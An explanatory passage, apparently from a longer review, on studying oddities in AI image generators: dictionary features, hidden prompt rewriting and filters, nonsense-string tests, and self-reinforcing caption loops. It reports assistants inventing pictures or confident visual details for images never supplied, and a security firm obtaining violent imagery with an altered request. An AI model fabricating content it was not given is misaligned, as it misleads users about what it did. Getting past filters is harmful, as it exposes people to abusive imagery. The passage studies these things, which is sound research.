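Researchers have also asked whether simpler methods steer a model better. The benchmark AxBench compares steering methods in language models, and Surkov and colleagues tested the question directly in an image generator, SDXL Turbo. They ran the model twice from the same noise, once for a bunny and once for a pig, then moved either features or whole activations from the pig run into the bunny run. For every kind of edit except deleting objects, eight of nine in all, moving features gave a better balance between making the requested change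 and preserving the rest of the picture. Surkov and colleagues still call the simpler method, moving whole activations, "highly effective". Moving more features gave results closer to that method's, as expected, because all the features together add up to nearly the whole activation.

With image models, someone who already has a picture of the desired result can do well without a dictionary by using the full activation difference, as in Xu's test. A dictionary is more useful to someone who has only a description or wants to know which components make up the change.

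### More data, shared spaces and chosen concepts

Some of the disagreement between dictionaries comes from too little training. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries trained on small amounts of text with one trained on 500 million tokens. For the language model Gemma-2-2B, the share of closely matching features rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. At 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to that of the 500-million-token run, so a researcher who checked only reconstruction would have stopped training long before the features settled.

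Ghosh and colleagues also describe two studies that make the disagreement look less serious. Lan and colleagues found that features from different dictionaries cover similar spaces, even when the dictionaries come from different language models. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features contribute little to reconstruction and lie in small subspaces that do recur. Two runs may therefore describe the same subspace using different axes. If this also holds for image generators, it would be safer to claim that a group of features together represents goblins than that the model has one particular goblin feature.

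El Harzli and colleagues avoid the problem by choosing the concepts themselves. Their supervised version gives every concept on a list, such as blond hair, a boat or a coffee cup, its own block of ten numbers. A concept's block has the same values for every prompt that mentions the concept and is zero for all other prompts. The network learns these values together with the matrix that turns them into a prompt's embedding. It needs no encoder because the researchers already know which concepts each prompt contains.

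They trained it on about 1,500 prompt embeddings from Stable Diffusion 3.5. In some settings, the training prompts never combined blond hair with blue eyes. When the researchers replaced the block for brown hair with the one for blond hair in those settings, the pictures showed blond, blue-eyed people. They inspected more than 50 such hair-colour changes by eye and found no failures, though the true failure rate could still be up to about 6%. They suggest that hair colour may be an easy case. Some edits also changed other parts of the picture.

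The method works on the text encoder's output, so it does not reveal what happens in the denoiser. Supervision solves the labelling problem, but it also means the method cannot discover anything missing from the list. This removes the main attraction of a dictionary for people who study oddities, which is that it might contain something nobody thought to name.

### From a catalogue to an oddity

The generator studies above used ordinary captions and editing tasks, and did not set out to explain publicly reported cases such as "Crungus" or Loab. Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025) made the closest attempt to find oddities with a dictionary, in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained a dictionary of 32,000 features on DINOv2, a network that analyses pictures but does not generate them. Because ordinary dictionaries depend heavily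 on the random seed, they used a more stable design in which every feature must be a weighted average of real data points.

They took 10,000 captioned pictures, had four generators draw each caption, and compared how strongly each feature appeared in the generated and the real pictures:

score = 1 / [1 + exp(−(average strength in generated pictures − average strength in real ones))]

A feature scores 0.5 when its two averages are equal, 0.9 when its average is 2.2 higher for the generated pictures, and 0.1 when it is 2.2 lower. Features scoring above 0.9 counted as exaggerated, and those below 0.1 as suppressed. Suppressed features included bird feeders, DVDs and the white space on documents. Palm trees, wooden backgrounds and dark shadows under animals were exaggerated. The scores of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 had a correlation of 0.82, while those of 1.5 correlated much less with PixArt's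 (0.41) and Kandinsky's (0.46). Many of the oddities therefore probably come from how a particular family of models was built or trained.

A catalogue can reveal flaws such as too little white space in documents, which few users would post about and a test designer would be unlikely to think of. The comparison also exposed copied templates, because some generated pictures matched their originals suspiciously well on almost every feature. But the dictionary describes finished pictures, so it can show what is missing but not where in the generator the cause lies. Bohacek and colleagues found that features rare in real pictures tended to have larger discrepancies, which suggests that the training data is one likely cause.

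A rare oddity would be hard to find this way. D-Scope, for example, indexes a feature only if it is active in at least 64 pictures. If a face appears once in every 10,000 pictures, researchers would need about 640,000 pictures to reach that number, even if the dictionary had a feature for it. A nonword is easier to study because they can generate as many pictures of it as they like. They could train several dictionaries from different seeds on ordinary prompts, then check which features "Crungus" activates. If it activated the same combination of fur, horns and grimacing faces in every dictionary, they could remove those features to see whether the creature disappears, and add them to a neutral prompt to see whether it comes back. Removing equally strong features unrelated to the creature would show how much of the effect comes from simply disturbing the network.

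## Image generation inside chat assistants, from 2025

Researchers can repeat a seed or remove a feature only in a model they can run themselves, so they can't do either through ChatGPT or Gemini. A language model may rewrite the request before the image model receives it, the companies keep the image model's parameters secret, and filters withhold some of the results. An odd picture could come from any of these stages, and the user usually sees only the finished picture.

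### What happens to the prompt

OpenAI's developer page *Image generation* explains that when a program asks a chat model such as GPT-5.5 for a picture, the chat model automatically revises the prompt. In the page's example, the request is for a "gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf". The revised prompt puts the scarf on the otter and adds that both animals are cute and the style heartwarming. If every picture showed the otter in the scarf, a user might look for the reason in the image model, even though the chat model had specified this in the revised prompt.

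Rewriting is a bigger problem for anyone testing nonwords. An assistant that receives "dravelin" could pass it on unchanged or replace it with "a small woodland creature with large eyes". In the second case the image model never receives the nonword, and a recurring creature may come from the language model rather than the image model. Developers can check for this because OpenAI returns the revised prompt with the picture. OpenAI's longer *Image generation* guide also describes a more direct route for making a single picture from one prompt. Sending "dravelin" by both routes would help show what the chat model contributes.

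The image model can also choose whether to draw a new picture or edit one already in the conversation, so a face from an earlier picture could reappear in a later one. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a "thinking mode" that can also search the web and develop a simple prompt into a more elaborate picture.

Prompt rewriting is older than the current assistants. Microsoft's *Prompt transformation* states that customers who use DALL-E 3 through Microsoft's cloud cannot turn rewriting off, and that it is not deterministic. Two pictures from the same prompt may therefore differ because the image model received different words, not just different noise. *ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026) cites an experiment in which 1,891 people wrote prompts to reproduce target pictures. DALL-E 3 did better than DALL-E 2, but automatic rewriting removed 58% of its advantage.

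### No seeds, missing pictures and new versions

The options OpenAI lists for its image tool cover size, quality, file format, compression, background, and whether to generate or edit. They don't include a seed, so an outsider can't hold the noise fixed while replacing "photo" with "photograph", as Yue and Vance did with Stable Diffusion. The alternative is to make many pictures with each wording and compare the totals.

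Filters distort those totals. In ChatGPT Images 2.0, one check can refuse a request before any drawing starts, another examines the text and pictures that go into the image model, and a third examines the finished picture. OpenAI tested the system with prompts written to produce forbidden pictures. In the ordinary mode, 685 of 3,112 pictures (22%) broke the rules, and the checks caught 658. In thinking mode, only 6.7% broke the rules, because OpenAI had trained that model to turn such requests into safe ones. A harmless picture may therefore come from a deliberate change to the request.

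Suppose an image model draws 100 pictures from a prompt, 20 of them gory, and the filter stops 18 of the gory ones. The user receives 82 pictures, and two of them (2.4%) are gory, compared with 20% of those the model drew. This is difficult to correct for because the share of pictures withheld depends on the subject. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, one version of the next model, GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, returned no picture for 89.1% of the test prompts about sexual content, but only 16.3% of those about violence and gore. Anyone counting oddities should at least record every refusal.

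The model may also change before anyone repeats a test. OpenAI announced one version in December 2025 in *The new ChatGPT Images is here* (2025), and version 2.0 followed in April 2026. It announced the next in *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) on 8 September and began rolling it out to users of every tier that day. By November there was a version 2.6, which is listed in OpenRouter's *Image generation* as the default for programs that use image models through its service.

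These releases were public, but smaller changes can be invisible. *GEB-Bench* (2026), a collection of test pictures made largely with gpt-image-2, records the model name in each request but notes that individual pictures carry no dated identifier for the system that produced them. Hidden instructions can change too. Popular AI reports that in December 2023 the researcher Derek Leben extracted instructions that told GPT-4 to specify people's gender and ancestry in image descriptions, giving each listed ancestry equal probability. The rule was gone a month later. Someone who compared pictures of "a doctor" before and after could have mistaken the change in instructions for a change in the image model.

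### Random strings in three systems

Because so much is hidden, one way to look for a system's tendencies is to give it a meaningless prompt. In *When AI Refuses to Dream*, Gonzalez (2026) did this with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, OpenAI's gpt-image-2, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image.

Gemini usually drew the string on an object. It turned 763530653 into a brass house number on a weathered wooden door. To see whether this was a coincidence, Gonzalez ran seven samples with nine-digit numbers, and all seven showed the number on an old metal object. Most were brass or steel plates, but one was a rusty licence plate and another was an antique key. Strings of 256 characters tended to become text on glowing computer screens. When Gonzalez asked for a picture merely inspired by a number, Gemini once returned only a correct explanation that 931360149 is a computer timestamp for a date in July 1999.

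OpenAI's model produced neat specification sheets for the strings, and in one case a diagram that labelled each part of a UUID, a standard 36-character identifier. Stable Diffusion's pictures contained no text and had no apparent connection to the strings. Their subjects included a container ship, workers in hard hats and a golden robotic bee.

Seven out of seven is decent evidence that Gemini had a strong tendency. By the same arithmetic as for a nonword that always gives the same creature, it rules out a failure rate above about 35%, but a rate of 30% is still possible. Gonzalez also chose the theme after seeing pictures, and the theme is fairly broad, since it includes both a licence plate and a key. There were exceptions elsewhere in the test. Gemini treated 186561909 as the years 1865 and 1909 and drew a genealogist's office, and one long string gave a mountain lake with a red canoe.

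The difference between the systems is much clearer than any percentage. OpenAI's system is very unlikely to have labelled the fields of a UUID correctly by accident, so some part of it must have recognised the format. Gonzalez suspects that something interprets the prompt before drawing begins. That fits OpenAI's description of its chat models. However, Google and OpenAI don't publish how their image models work, and an image model might recognise a UUID without help.

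Gonzalez's conclusion that Stable Diffusion ignored the strings needs another test, because the embedding of a meaningless string could have led to the container ship. Since Stable Diffusion 3.5 is an open model, anyone could run each string, and other strings for comparison, with the same 50 seeds. Gonzalez is right if the subject depends only on the seed, but if one string mostly gives ships and the others don't, the model was responding to that string.

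### The missing photograph

In May 2026 users began sharing disturbing pictures that ChatGPT generated when asked to restore an old photograph they had not attached. In *ChatGPT and Gemini are 'restoring' blank images into creepy, unsettling nightmare-fuel*, Gangwar (2026) traces the trend to a post by a user named Kris Kashtanova. The request implied that the photograph was strange and discouraged a text reply. Gangwar tried it in two assistants, attaching either nothing or a blank white image.

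| What Gangwar supplied | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| No image | Pointed out that the image was missing | Invented pictures, mostly odd but harmless; one was too disturbing to publish |
| A blank white image | Invented odd and sometimes disgusting pictures | Returned the blank image |

The BBC reported in June that Mindgard, a British security firm, had obtained violent and sexualised pictures from ChatGPT with a slightly altered request, and that OpenAI had since added safeguards.

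The pictures were most likely disturbing because the request hinted at something strange, and a system that has to invent a photograph has little else to go on. The pressure to answer with a picture may explain why the assistants drew anything, but not what they drew. It also wasn't enough on its own, because ChatGPT still pointed out the missing file. Gangwar guesses that the command to create an image combined with the other constraints to cause the behaviour.

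Gemini handled a blank image without trouble but went wrong when no image was attached, while ChatGPT went wrong with the blank image and refused when there was no attachment. Restoring a blank image is an unusual task that might have made the image model behave unpredictably, but neither kind of input caused failures in both systems. Gangwar shows only a few pictures, however, and other people had reported that ChatGPT invented scenes without any attachment. Its refusal in Gangwar's test could reflect chance or a change that OpenAI had already made.

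Chat models also invent missing pictures when they answer only in text. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from questions in 20 categories and tested models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. Adding instructions of the kind researchers often use in tests raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most models. This makes it more plausible that being forced to answer is part of the explanation, since the wording around a question clearly affects whether a model reports that something is missing.

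The invented details also depended on the subject. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of medical image that they had not supplied, repeating each question with 200 seeds. The answers reported diseases, including heart attacks and skin cancer, more often than normal findings. A medical question suggests that something may be wrong with the patient, much as a hint of strangeness does with a photograph. *Mirage Probes* (2026) found a pattern in such models' activations that accompanies these answers, and separated it into two mechanisms. Neither study tested image generation, but their results would apply most directly if the chat model first described an imaginary photograph and the image model then drew it.

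A planned test could separate these causes without asking for anything disturbing. Each request would imply a cheerful photograph, an odd one, or nothing in particular. It would either allow the assistant to ask questions or forbid it to, and it would come with no image, a blank one, or a real damaged photograph. Running each of the 18 combinations 50 times would take 900 conversations. If the hint determines the subject, cheerful requests should produce cheerful pictures even when the image is blank. If being forced to answer matters, allowing questions should reduce the number of invented pictures without much changing what they show. If the blank image is the trigger, disturbing scenes should appear with neutral requests too. On a service that returns the revised prompt, researchers could check whether that prompt already described the scene. They would need to count refusals, since the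 filters remove some of the worst results.

Many users asked the assistant what had happened. ChatGPT told Gangwar that the blank file had no recoverable content and that the scene was a hallucination, then agreed that it should have said so at the start. This explanation isn't evidence of the cause, because the chat model generates it as new text and nothing shows that it has access to the image model's activations. Gangwar already knew whatever was correct in the explanation, such as the file being blank. Asadi and colleagues also found no noticeable differences between models' reasoning about absent images and their reasoning about real ones, so fluency doesn't indicate that an explanation is true.

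### Describing a picture and drawing it again

An assistant that both reads and generates images can take its own output as input, and small biases can then accumulate. Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) studied this with two open models in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*. Stable Diffusion XL generated an image from a prompt, LLaVA described the image in at most 50 words, and the description became the next prompt.

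The experiment started from 100 prompts that a search program had made as different from one another as possible. It ran each prompt at seven settings of LLaVA's temperature, which controls the randomness of its word choice, for a total of 700 runs of 100 rounds each. One run began with a prime minister reading strategy documents during a military crisis. The pictures changed to people reading in a library, then to the library's architecture, and finally to a luxurious red room.

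Hintze and colleagues sorted the final descriptions from all the runs into 12 groups, including stormy lighthouses, Gothic cathedrals, palatial interiors and cities at night. They call the results "visual elevator music". The change from one description to the next levelled off after about 20 rounds. It stayed larger at high temperatures, but the same motifs appeared at every setting.

The figure of 12 motifs is approximate because it depends partly on the sorting method. When the researchers sorted the descriptions from each temperature separately, the best number of groups was mostly between 15 and 20, but a whole collection can't really contain fewer motifs than one of its parts. Some groups were also broad, such as sports and action, or domestic scenes and food. The runs became much more generic, but they did not all end at the same picture.

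A loop can produce this result even if each round has only a slight bias. Suppose that a picture is either a prime minister or a lighthouse. In each round a prime minister has a 30% chance of turning into a lighthouse, and a lighthouse has a 2% chance of turning into a prime minister. For a run that starts with a prime minister,

chance of a lighthouse after n rounds = 0.9375 × (1 − 0.68ⁿ)

This is 30% after one round, 80% after five and nearly 94% after 20. Lighthouses dominate because runs reach them easily and seldom leave them, even if they are uncommon in the prompts. A settled run in the invented example can also change later. Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them, AIs veer ...* reports that in runs of up to 1,000 rounds, pictures that had settled after about 100 rounds sometimes switched abruptly to another stock motif several hundred rounds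 later.

The researchers then combined four image generators with four captioning models and ran each of the 16 pairs 40 times. The choice of captioning model accounted for 13.6% of the variation in how much the descriptions changed per round, and the choice of generator for only 0.2%. These figures measure only the speed of drift, so they don't show which model determines the final motif.

The 50-word limit probably contributes, because a short description leaves out most of a picture and the generator fills the gaps with whatever usually goes with the remaining words. Hintze and colleagues tried longer descriptions with another generator but could not compare the drift fairly, because their similarity measure behaves differently for long texts. Hintze attributes the particular motifs to the training pictures, which reflect what people like to photograph. Testing this would require training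 models on different collections of pictures and checking whether the motifs change.

*Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) also found that such a loop settles quickly. CLIP similarity between consecutive pictures was generally above 0.75 from the second round onward, whether the loop began with text or with a photograph of a face. This is weaker evidence of convergence than the common motifs, because pictures that change only slightly each round can still end up very different from where they started.

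Loab also persisted through many rounds of processing, but Swanson chose which pictures to continue with. These loops ran without anyone selecting images, and they usually ended in bland pictures rather than gory ones.

### Copying a copy

In *Latent Archetypes*, the artist Bruno (2026) runs the loop without an explicit description. Bruno gives ChatGPT a painting, asks for the most faithful copy possible, then repeatedly submits the latest copy with the same request. ChatGPT has no memory of the earlier copies. The originals include works by Botticelli, Leonardo, Manet and Hockney. Almost nothing seems to change at first, but the differences accumulate until the picture has drifted well away from the painting.

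Bruno reports that after many copies the drift may slow down and the pictures may stay within one family of forms. These forms are the "archetypes" of the title, which Bruno explains as arrangements that the system reproduces more easily than others. The same idea applies to the lighthouse that is hard to leave. Here, however, the picture itself goes back into the system, so it can carry details that would not fit into 50 words. That may be why the first copies look so faithful, although a chat model could still be adding its own description without showing it to the user.

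The project is an artwork and doesn't measure similarity, so it can't show how often the drift stops. Bruno labels some series with a version of ChatGPT from February 2026 and others with one from July, and OpenAI released a new image model in between. OpenAI has since announced that version 2.5 can make repeated edits without degrading picture quality. That claim is about edits within one conversation, while Bruno starts afresh for each copy, so the newer model might still drift.

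Even a sequence that stops changing could have kept a simplified version of its original. To test this, researchers could copy ten paintings 100 times each, repeat every sequence ten times, and ask people to sort the final pictures without knowing where they came from. The final forms depend on the originals if people can still group the pictures by painting, but come from the system if sequences from Botticelli and Hockney end up in the same groups.
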